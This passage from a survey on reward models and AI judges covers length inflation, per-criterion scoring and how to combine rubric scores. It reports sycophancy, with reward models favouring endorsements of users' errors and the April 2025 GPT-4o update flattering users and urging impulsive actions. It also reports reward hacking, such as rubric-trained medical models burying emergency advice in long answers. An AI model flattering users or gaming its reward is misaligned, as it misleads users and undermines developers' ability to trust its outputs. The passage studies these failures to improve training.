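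Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score endorsing a user's error higher than correcting it. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsements had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The team then sampled several ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Larger samples made the chosen response more likely to endorse the error on prompts where endorsements had the higher average reward, and less likely on the others.

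Optimisation can therefore reduce flattery as well as increase it, depending on the reward. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the reward will favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person may believe the misconception in the prompt. Arena voters strongly prefer responses that agree with invalid moral claims, which is consistent with this idea, but Shapira and colleagues haven't tested it.

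### Longer answers and the cost of shortening them

Length was an early example. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained a reward model on WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions. Annotators had preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores for answers to the same question correlated with length at 0.72. After reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When the team compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

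The preference for length had therefore grown before reinforcement learning began. The reward model's predictions had low confidence for most pairs, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. Length was probably an easy pattern to learn from data in which quality was hard to detect. The effect was weaker on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where about half the gain in reward remained among answers of similar length.

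Current reward models can still have this effect. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on prompts from Arena with a public reward model from 2025. They tested the models on Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval, which AI judges score. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the larger model's average response doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. On AlpacaEval, the smaller model's average response grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, but its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

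The larger model also improved without the extra length when Li and colleagues trained it with a reward that shrank as a response got longer relative to others for the same prompt. It scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with responses averaging 1,178 tokens.

A cruder penalty can do harm. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every token while training a small Llama model. With the heaviest penalty, responses averaged 170 tokens instead of 204. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on open-ended trivia questions and didn't change on multiple-choice questions.

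Lamparth and colleagues argue that the length penalty redirected the training towards confidence. Hedges take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to favour confident responses anyway. The penalty caused the loss of accuracy, since training without it left accuracy unchanged. But confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so a shift towards confidence may not fully explain the loss. Shorter responses may also give a model fewer words in which to work out an answer. Repeating the experiment with a reward model that doesn't favour confidence would help separate the two explanations.

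### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, shows how a preference for agreement can reach the public. The company released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had seen that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

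OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

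A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering response scores 0.3 lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the total weight, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.22. If it has half the weight, flattery raises the reward by 0.10. Training encourages flattery once the thumbs signal has more than 37.5% of the weight.

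These numbers are invented because OpenAI didn't publish its weights or any experiment that isolated one change. It called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the user results, and later called this the wrong decision. None of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically. The user trial was also a poor check on the new signal, because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings. If people like being flattered, a flattering model will do well on both the signal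 and the trial.

### Which criteria AI judges follow

Developers often use an AI judge in place of annotators, and its overall verdicts hide trade-offs too. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, examined these with Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They asked four judges to rate each answer on five criteria as well as overall, without telling them how to weigh the criteria. They then calculated how closely models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores:

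| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations don't show that style caused the verdicts. A judge may settle on a winner first and then rate its style higher, as a human annotator might. The figures also compare whole models, and a model that is good at one thing is often good at others. Safety was unlikely to correlate strongly with the overall score, because most of the models had nearly identical safety scores.

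Feuer and colleagues got more direct evidence by editing the answers of the highest-scoring model. Changing one important fact in each answer, such as turning "always" into "never", lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

The edits weren't equally severe, since the sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the error affected one fact. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a small model from 2024 and may have missed some of the errors. Still, a developer who used it to choose between models would penalise a short answer far more than a wrong one.

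### Exact scores and a rule to defer

To rule out missed errors, Pan and colleagues told judges which response was better on each criterion. Their test, TradeoffBench, uses simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion, with pass-or-fail criteria for correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. Judges had to name the response that dominated, or declare the pair undecided if the criteria conflicted. The researchers told them not to invent weights or count how many criteria each response won.

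Six open models, run without step-by-step reasoning, correctly handled all 2,855 pairs that had no conflict. But on the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

Many of these choices depended on the order of the responses. When Pan and colleagues swapped the order, only 577 of the 2,233 picks, about a quarter, stayed with the same response. All 577 went to the response that won more criteria. GLM-4-9B, the model with the 81% rate, chose by position alone on 766 pairs.

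Counting the criteria each response wins gives every criterion equal weight, so a correct answer matters no more than using a required word. The participants in HUMAINE also usually preferred the response that won more criteria, but they sometimes let one criterion outweigh two or three others, and a judge that only counts would get those cases wrong.

Reasoning almost eliminated the fault. Three open models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on exact scores, and they still chose the better response whenever one dominated the other.

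But a judge can't work out which weights the developer wants by reasoning alone. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. When instructed to defer on conflicts, it never named a winner. Without instructions on how to handle trade-offs, it named one in 176 of the 400 presentations. In 119 of these (29.8% of all presentations), it didn't state the trade-off behind its choice. It had usually scored the criteria correctly, so misreading the responses explains few of these verdicts. The required output format also differed between the two conditions, which may account for some of the change.

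Most annotators also choose a winner, which isn't necessarily a mistake when the instructions allow it. But a reward model trained on verdicts like these will learn how much weight the judge gave each criterion, and nobody will have a record of those weights.

A judge can follow a rule to defer only if it recognises the conflict. Pan and colleagues also tested reasoning judges on the 23 conflicting MultiPref pairs on which all four annotators had agreed about every criterion. Despite instructions to defer, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations, and one open model did so in 35 of 46. In every such case, the judge's own criterion scores showed the winner dominating the other response.

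The judges may simply have assessed the responses differently from the annotators. They may also show a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found a halo effect when AI judges graded several qualities of an essay in a single call. Asking for each score in a separate call halved the effect.

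## Does scoring each criterion separately work better?

Some developers have annotators rate each criterion and train a reward model to predict every rating, rather than training it only on overall preferences. Such a model could give the day-trip plan with the nonexistent train a high score for helpfulness and a low one for truthfulness. In most direct comparisons, though, separate scores alone pick the better response no more accurately than a single overall score, and sometimes much less accurately. Models that use both are usually the most accurate.

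### From ratings to a reward

A per-criterion reward model differs from a single-score one mainly in its last layer. Both use a language model to turn the prompt and response into a long list of numbers. A single-score model uses one set of weights to convert this list into a reward. A per-criterion model uses a separate set for each criterion, so it produces five scores for five criteria, but all the criteria share the rest of the network.

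Bradley-Terry training requires only a record of which response won. A per-criterion model is trained by regression, which minimises the squared difference between each predicted score and the annotators' rating. To rank responses, the developer must then combine the scores, for example in a weighted sum.

### The HelpSteer ratings

NVIDIA built its HelpSteer datasets for this kind of training. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) released 37,000 responses rated for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, as well as overall helpfulness. Earlier datasets didn't record why one response was more helpful than another, so a model could learn to favour long but unhelpful responses.

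The first dataset had one annotator per response. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), had at least three people rate each of 21,362 responses on the same five scales, from 0 to 4. The team kept the three most similar sets of ratings for each response and dropped about 10% of the samples because annotators still disagreed too much about helpfulness. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first round to 0.79 in the final data. Some of that gain came from clearer guidelines, but some came from discarding the ratings of annotators who disagreed with the others and may have weighed the criteria differently.

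The table shows how closely each criterion's ratings followed the helpfulness ratings:

| Criterion | Correlation in HelpSteer | Correlation in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2. Correctness therefore accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness, and rating both adds little information. The team thinks factual accuracy mattered more in this dataset because nearly all the responses were coherent. Coherence averaged 3.6 out of 4, which left little variation to affect helpfulness. The same people rated correctness and helpfulness, so a halo effect could also have raised the correlation.

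The verbosity figure suggests that these annotators, unlike Arena's voters, hardly rewarded length. The NVIDIA team argues that a model with a separate verbosity score can learn to distinguish length from quality.

### How ArmoRM sets its weights

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that scores 19 criteria and changes their weights from prompt to prompt. They built it in four steps:

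1. Take an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model that has already learned from overall preferences, and freeze it.
2. Add a layer that predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and fit it by linear regression to ratings from eight datasets.
3. Subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from every other score. The team chose each multiple so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset.
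4. Train a small "gating network" that reads the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, which add up to one. The reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores.

Because the gating network weights the criteria differently for different prompts, the same score differences can produce different winners. Suppose one response scores 0.6 higher than another on helpfulness, 0.4 lower on truthfulness and the same on everything else. If the network weights helpfulness at 0.5 and truthfulness at 0.2 for a travel question, that response wins by 0.22. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.6 for a medical question, it loses by 0.12.

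The gating network learned these weights from ten datasets of overall preferences, using the Bradley-Terry loss, so ArmoRM still reflects the annotators' trade-offs. However, a developer can inspect the weights for any prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, does not summarise ArmoRM's gating as one fixed direction because the weighting changes with each prompt. The network reads only the prompt, so it can't adjust the weights to the responses. For instance, it can't raise the weight on truthfulness when one response contains a dangerous error.

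ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a 2024 test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it was built on. But ArmoRM was also trained on hundreds of thousands of additional ratings and about a million preference pairs, so the improvement can't be credited to separate scores alone.

### The same responses, labelled both ways

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, made a fairer comparison. Annotators rated the HelpSteer2 responses on the five scales and also said which response in each pair they preferred, and by how much. The team then trained versions of one 70-billion-parameter Llama model on different labels:

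| Labels used for training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall preferences | 91.5 |
| Overall preferences, with strong ones counting more | 92.7 |
| Ratings on all five criteria | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then overall preferences with strong ones counting more | 93.7 |

The test has about 3,000 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of roughly a point, and most of these differences could be chance. The results show no sign that the four extra criteria helped. A helpfulness rating is itself an overall judgment, so the best model in the table learned from two kinds of overall judgment and no separate criteria.

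Ratings and preferences are not quite interchangeable. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record such small differences.

Scores this high also leave little room to tell models apart, and newer tests are harder. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases, most of which require the model to pick one good response out of four. According to *RightDiff* (2026), RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors and avoids favoring a response for its polished style.

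In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of scoring responses with an AI judge. The judge either gave each response a single overall score or marked each item of a rubric written for that prompt as met, partly met or not met, and those marks were combined in a weighted average. On RewardBench 2, the overall score achieved 80.0, the rubric 77.0 and the two together 84.7. The rubric did worse by itself but contained information that the overall score lacked.

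Adding small programs to check requirements such as word limits raised the result to 85.1. Skywork-Reward-V2, a much smaller model that learned a single score from preference pairs, scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 and was slightly ahead on RM-Bench (92.8 to 91.1). Skywork's model was better on factual accuracy (84.6 to 79.5) and safety (96.7 to 92.2), while the combined system was better on mathematics (88.1 to 77.6) and precise instructions (71.0 to 66.2). The two systems differ in too many ways to tell from these results which design is better, but a model that learns a single score is still competitive.

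### Learning from both at once

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network on both preference pairs, which are plentiful, and careful ratings on several criteria, which are scarce. They hoped that each kind of label could make up for the other's weaknesses.

The network has two output layers, or "heads", on top of a shared language model. One head learns to give an overall reward from preference pairs, and the other learns to score each criterion from ratings. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs and the squared error of the criterion scores.

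The pairs and the ratings can come from different prompts. After training, a developer can use the overall reward, the average of the criterion scores, or the average of both.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues support the design with two theorems. The first assumes, among other things, that ratings and overall preferences tend to point the same way. It then gives a lower limit:

average criterion score ≥ c × overall reward − ε

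A response with a high overall reward therefore can't have a very low average across the criteria. The minimum average depends on the constants c and ε. If c is 0.8 and ε is 1, a response with a reward of 4 must average at least 2.2, and one with a reward of 3 must average at least 1.4. These are only minimums, so the second response could still have the higher average. An average can also hide a serious failure. For example, scores of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 0 average 3, even if the 0 is for correctness.

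The second theorem states that, with enough data, joint training gives both heads a smaller expected error than training either alone. The pairs and the ratings both provide information about the shared network, so using both gives a more precise estimate of it. This assumes that the same version of the shared network is best for both tasks. If overall preferences depended on qualities that the ratings didn't cover, the two losses could favor different versions of the network.

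In tests, joint training greatly improved the criterion scores. The table gives accuracy when the average criterion score picks the winner, and guessing would score about 50:

| Base model | Source of ratings | RewardBench, ratings only | RewardBench, joint | RM-Bench, ratings only | RM-Bench, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 | 50.2 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 2B | HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 51.8 | 54.1 |
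| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 | 57.2 | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B | HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 52.0 | 64.4 |

UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT models, and HelpSteer2's come from people. With either source, models trained on ratings alone scored close to chance on RM-Bench in three of the four set-ups.

The overall reward also improved with Gemma 2B, where its RewardBench score rose from 68.2 to 72.8 in the UltraFeedback set-up and from 64.2 to 71.0 in the HelpSteer2 set-up. However, the joint models learned from two datasets, compared with one for the models they beat, so some of the gain may come from more data. Turning the ratings into extra preference pairs for the single-score model would have been a useful control.

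The team also tested how well the rewards worked as targets for optimising an assistant. They used reinforcement learning and, separately, picked the highest-scoring of up to 405 responses to each prompt. They then scored the results with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on much more preference data, as a stand-in for human judgment.

When the assistant was trained with reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of prompt, the single-score model's reward kept rising, but the stand-in's score rose slowly and then fell because the assistant had learned to exploit flaws in the reward. With the joint model, the stand-in's score kept rising. The joint model also did best with Gemma 2B when the prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data. In that experiment, the team used only rated responses that also appeared in the preference pairs, so the advantage could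 come from extra labels but not from extra text. With the stronger Mistral 7B, the single-score model showed no clear sign of exploitation on unfamiliar prompts.

Training the two kinds of model separately and averaging their outputs worked less well. At picking the best of many responses, this combination did worse than the single-score model alone because the criterion scores were weak. In the joint model, the overall reward alone did about as well as the average of both heads. The ratings seem to help by improving the shared network during training, and a developer could ignore the criterion scores afterwards.

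The experiment used a single-score model in place of human judgment, so it shows that the joint model's assistant wrote responses with higher overall scores, but not whether those responses were more truthful or safer.

### What an overall verdict dilutes

Even if separate scores don't predict overall preferences better, they reveal much more about each criterion. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, calculate how much more. Suppose a judge compares two responses, and let d be the gap between them on truthfulness. If the judge considers only truthfulness, the log-odds are k × d. If the judge gives an overall verdict, they are

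k × (w × d + weighted gaps on all other criteria)

where w is the weight on truthfulness. The team compares the two using Fisher information, which measures how precisely repeated judgments can pin down d. When both comparisons are close to even, the overall verdict carries w² times as much information as the specific one.

The first day-trip annotator gives truthfulness a weight of 0.3. An overall verdict from that annotator carries 9% as much information about truthfulness as a direct comparison, so it takes about 11 overall verdicts to match one direct comparison. With 13 equally weighted criteria, it takes 169. In practice the numbers are higher, because the calculation assumes that the gaps on the other criteria are known, and an overall verdict doesn't reveal them.

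This is a good argument for separate labels when a developer wants to measure or improve one criterion, but it doesn't show that they are better for learning which response people prefer overall. Suppose a project collects 1,300 comparisons and has 13 equally important criteria. Under the same assumptions, 100 comparisons on each criterion, combined with the right weights, measure the overall gap just as precisely as 1,300 overall verdicts. If the criteria differ in importance, overall verdicts are more precise than splitting the comparisons evenly. Overall verdicts also don't require anyone to know the weights.

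The argument also assumes that judges can assess one criterion without being swayed by the rest, which the halo effect makes doubtful.

Motwani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write stories. A frozen copy of the model compared stories on one criterion at a time, and they added a new criterion every 100 training steps. Professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

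Further tests suggest that judging by comparison mattered more for stories than adding the criteria gradually. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each version's stories to the original model's, and how much each version improved on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations:

| Training method | Story win rate | Improvement on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the whole rubric | 57.5% | 8.3% |
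| Comparisons, without adding criteria gradually | 69.6% | not reported |
| Scores, adding criteria gradually | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Comparisons, adding criteria gradually | 73.9% | 14.6% |

For medical conversations, adding criteria gradually accounted for most of the extra improvement. Motwani and colleagues point out that medical criteria, such as whether a response lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to check than criteria for stories, such as whether the plot is clear.

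When the team trained models on a single story criterion, performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. They would have missed the decline without a judgment of overall quality.

### Pairs that differ for a known reason

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, keep the usual format of a preferred and a rejected response but choose pairs whose difference they can trace to a named criterion. For a criterion such as "cite primary sources", the method works as follows:

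1. A language model writes prompts for which the criterion might matter, and several models produce 20 responses to each.
2. An AI judge scores every response from 1 to 10 on the criterion. In a separate request that doesn't mention the criterion, it scores overall quality.
3. The team keeps a prompt only if the responses that meet the criterion also have higher overall quality, by between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. This should remove cases where the criterion is irrelevant, such as citing sources in a poem.
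4. The team pairs a response that meets the criterion with one that doesn't, and calculates an attribution ratio:

attribution ratio = criterion gap / (criterion gap or overall gap, whichever is larger)

They discard pairs with a ratio below 0.6. A pair with a criterion gap of 4 and an overall gap of 3 has a ratio of 1 and can stay. A pair with a criterion gap of 2 and an overall gap of 5 has a ratio of 0.4, which suggests that something besides the citations made one response better.

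A high ratio doesn't prove that the criterion caused the difference in quality, since the response with citations might also be longer. Editing a response to change only that criterion would be a stronger test.

Qwen3-8B scored higher after training on 20,000 of these synthetic pairs than after training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. It scored 35.0 compared with 32.3 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, and 74.5 compared with 59.0 on a creative writing test. These figures come from single training runs, and the two datasets also differ in their prompts and responses.

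A comparison using one pool of responses is more informative about the method. Choosing pairs by overall quality alone gave a score of 31.7 on IFBench, choosing them by the criterion alone gave 31.0, and using both gave 35.0. On a test of Chinese legal work, the scores were 42.5, 44.1 and 47.9, in the same order. As in the experiments with joint training and with rubrics, the criterion and the overall verdict were more useful together than either was alone.

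### What written criteria leave out

The overall verdict is worth keeping partly because it can reflect qualities that nobody thought to list or that people find hard to describe. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of people's preferences depends on such qualities. They collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts and set 42 tasks, such as predicting which papers won prizes, which code changes were accepted and which stories got the most upvotes.

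For each task, they compared three kinds of model. The first used only programs that check a text automatically, for example by running software tests. The second added written criteria, which a language model scored. The third learned directly from the texts and people's decisions, and could also use the criterion scores. The share of preference that criteria can express, which the authors call "articulable", is

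(accuracy of the second model − chance) / (accuracy of the third model − chance)

with accuracy measured by AUC, for which chance is 0.5. For upvotes on short stories, the second model achieved 0.665 and the third 0.792, which gives a share of 57%.

Criteria that could be put into words accounted for at least 85% of preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, compared with 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Individual tasks varied more, and in some coding tasks the criteria missed up to 28%.

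The team may have missed some criteria, so they used four automated methods to search for more. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC for story upvotes from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that an unlimited search would reach only 0.668. Better instructions for the judge and other ways of combining the scores didn't close the gap either.

The directly trained model might also have learned irrelevant patterns, such as the time of day when people posted. The team looked for such patterns and corrected for those they found, but they may have missed some. They don't claim that the whole gap comes from knowledge people can't put into words.

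The gap affected which texts the models chose. When the second and third models picked different papers as the most cited, the third was right 4.4 times as often as the second. When they disagreed about story upvotes, it was right 1.5 times as often.

### From short stories to chat responses

These results apply only loosely to chat. Spangher and colleagues studied decisions people had already made in ordinary life, while annotators compare two responses because a project asked them to. Upvotes and citations also combine many people's reactions. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision, so one annotator's choice might be easier to express as criteria. But one person's choice also reflects more individual taste and noise, which this method largely excludes.

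The closest match to chat is probably a question-and-answer site where the asker accepts one answer. On one such site for mathematics, automatic correctness checks barely predicted which answer the asker accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Written criteria, such as a brief and clear argument, reached about 0.65. When the criteria and the directly trained model favoured different answers, the model was right 1.4 times as often as the criteria. So even for mathematical questions, people's overall verdicts reflected something that the written criteria missed.

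Movva and colleagues' automatically discovered features allow a rough comparison with AI chat responses. On average, they captured about two thirds of a reward model's gain over chance. At face value, that share is similar to the one for creative writing, but a longer search for features would probably have captured more.

The share probably also depends on the request. A rubric can cover most of what matters in the day-trip plan, such as whether the trains exist and whether the user has time for lunch. A developer has more reason to keep the overall verdict when the request is to make the same trip sound romantic.

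## How should separate scores be combined, and who sets the weights?

A developer with separate scores for helpfulness, truthfulness, style and harm still needs a rule for combining them into one score or verdict. The choice of rule can change which response wins, even when the separate scores stay the same. Under some rules, a high style score can offset a low truthfulness score, so good headings in a travel plan can make up for including a train that doesn't exist.

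### Five rules

The most common rule is a fixed weighted sum, as in the additive model, divided by the total weight:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where each s is the score on one criterion. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for correctness and 2 points for each of three style items, or 11 in all. A wrong but polished answer scores 6/11 and a correct but plain one scores 5/11. Whoever wrote the rubric probably thought correctness mattered most, but the style items together outweigh it.

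If correctness were worth 7 points, the correct answer would score higher, 7/13 to 6/13. Adding a fourth style item would then make the wrong answer score higher again, 8/15 to 7/15.

A gate, or veto, sets the whole score to zero if the response fails an essential criterion:

score = gate × weighted sum

where the gate is 1 if the response passes every essential criterion and 0 if it doesn't. If correctness is essential, the wrong answer scores 0 and the plain one still scores 5/11, however many style items the rubric has. (ArmoRM's "gating network" is something else, since it only chooses weights.) But a gate makes errors in judging correctness more expensive. A judge who wrongly fails a correct, polished answer takes away all 11 points instead of 5. And if all of a model's attempts fail the gate, they all score zero, so the model can't learn which attempt came closest.

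*Safe RLHF*, the project that collected separate labels for helpfulness and safety, used a constraint:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average harm ≤ limit

During training, the model's reward is helpfulness − λ × harm. The weight λ rises while average harm is above a limit chosen by the developer and falls while it is below. Training therefore determines the weight, which is useful if it is easier to decide how much harm is acceptable than how much helpfulness to give up to avoid a unit of harm. However, the limit applies to an average, so safe responses can offset a dangerous one. If negative scores mean a response is safe, nine responses at −1 and one at +8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero.

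A developer can also let users set the weights when they run the model, so that a tutoring company and a law firm can choose different ones.

The last rule names a winner only if every permitted set of weights gives the same one. Pan and colleagues subtract response B's utility from response A's and calculate the smallest and largest gap across those sets. A wins if the smallest gap is above zero, B wins if the largest is below zero, and otherwise the rule defers.

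For the day-trip pair, the gap is 0.6 × helpfulness weight − 0.4 × truthfulness weight + 0.3 × style weight. Suppose each of the four weights must lie between 0.2 and 0.4. The worst case for A puts 0.4 on truthfulness and 0.2 on everything else, and A still wins by 0.02, so nobody has to choose exact weights. If truthfulness can weigh as much as 0.5 and style as little as 0.1, B can win by 0.05, so the rule defers.

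Pan and colleagues applied the range of 0.2 to 0.4 to HUMAINE's four criteria. The rule then produced a winner in 80.5% of comparisons, up from the 78.0% in which one response dominated. The additional comparisons were all three-to-one conflicts. Participants chose against the rule's winner more often in these conflicts than in comparisons with a dominant response.

In another version, the trust, ethics and safety criterion could weigh up to 0.55, while the cap for the other three stayed at 0.4. Those three could then add up to as little as 0.45, so trust, ethics and safety was the only criterion on which a lone objection was enough to make the rule defer. This version named a winner in 79.7% of comparisons.

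Deferring also helps identify where a simpler rule is likely to go wrong. Picking whichever response wins more criteria gives a verdict in 88% of comparisons. The 0.2-to-0.4 range would have left 8% of those verdicts undecided, and that 8% contained 54% of the rule's disagreements with participants. A developer could send those cases to a person. Leaving them to an AI judge is riskier, since AI judges often name a winner without stating the trade-off behind it.

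### What a model learns from a weighted sum

If a rubric lets easy items make up for a hard one, training rewards a model for exploiting this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment on medical questions with Qwen3-4B, a small model. An AI judge checked each answer against a rubric for that question, and the weighted sum of the item scores was the reward.

The researchers then measured "coverage", the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, and "appropriateness", the score on criteria that physicians wrote and the model never trained on. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the emergency referral in text.

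The researchers found this incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer that dropped the advice and added a medical term would therefore score higher than the original.

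They next changed how the criteria were combined. One alternative sorts them into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

group score = total weight of the group × (1 if every criterion passes, otherwise 0)

Their own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a "failure clause", a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

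| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Changing the weights didn't help, but all three alternatives to adding up separate criteria did. A single overall score worked as well as ProRubric, and so did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group. These results are therefore better evidence against adding up many small items than for a veto.

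All the trained models in the table still scored well below the untrained one on appropriateness. Length may be part of the reason. The weighted-sum model's answers were four times as long as the untrained model's, and the tighter limit cut that length by 42%, which still left answers more than twice as long as the untrained model's. ProRubric's answers were over three times as long. The rewards for different groups are still added together, so extra material can still raise the total.

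An AI judge, not a clinician, scored both measures. But two AI judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model to the weighted-sum model, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

A simpler method, training the same model to imitate example answers, did better on these two measures. The model scored 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric, though it lost 5.7 points on medical exam questions. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

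Grouping unrelated criteria can backfire. If the 11-point rubric grouped correctness with one style item, the correct but plain answer would fail that group and score 0, while the wrong but polished answer would keep 4 points for the other two style items.

### A gate on essential criteria

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. Its rubrics label each criterion "essential" or "additional". A response gets no reward if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly satisfies two or more of them. Otherwise, its reward is the weighted sum of its scores.

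They compared their method with training that rewards only a correct final answer, using three sets of training data. The table shows average scores over 15 benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 73.5:

| Training data | Final answer only | Rubric with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

These gains can't be credited to the gate alone, because the rubric method also rewards intermediate steps, uses a program to check facts where possible, and rescales scores to separate similar responses. For both methods, Yu and colleagues reported the saved version of the model that did best on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates all the trained models' scores slightly.

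A gate also depends on an accurate judge. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained assessed 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but it assessed every criterion correctly for only 87.3% of responses. On responses designed to fool it, it gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time, or 21.2% without the program's checks. With a gate, undeserved credit on an essential criterion can release the reward for everything else.

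### Equal weights with unequal effects

The weights a developer sets may not match each criterion's influence on the ranking, because that influence also depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose two criteria each have a weight of 0.5, and responses typically differ by 0.4 on the first and 0.1 on the second. These differences change the total by 0.20 and 0.05, so the first criterion has four times as much influence. Equal influence would require weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

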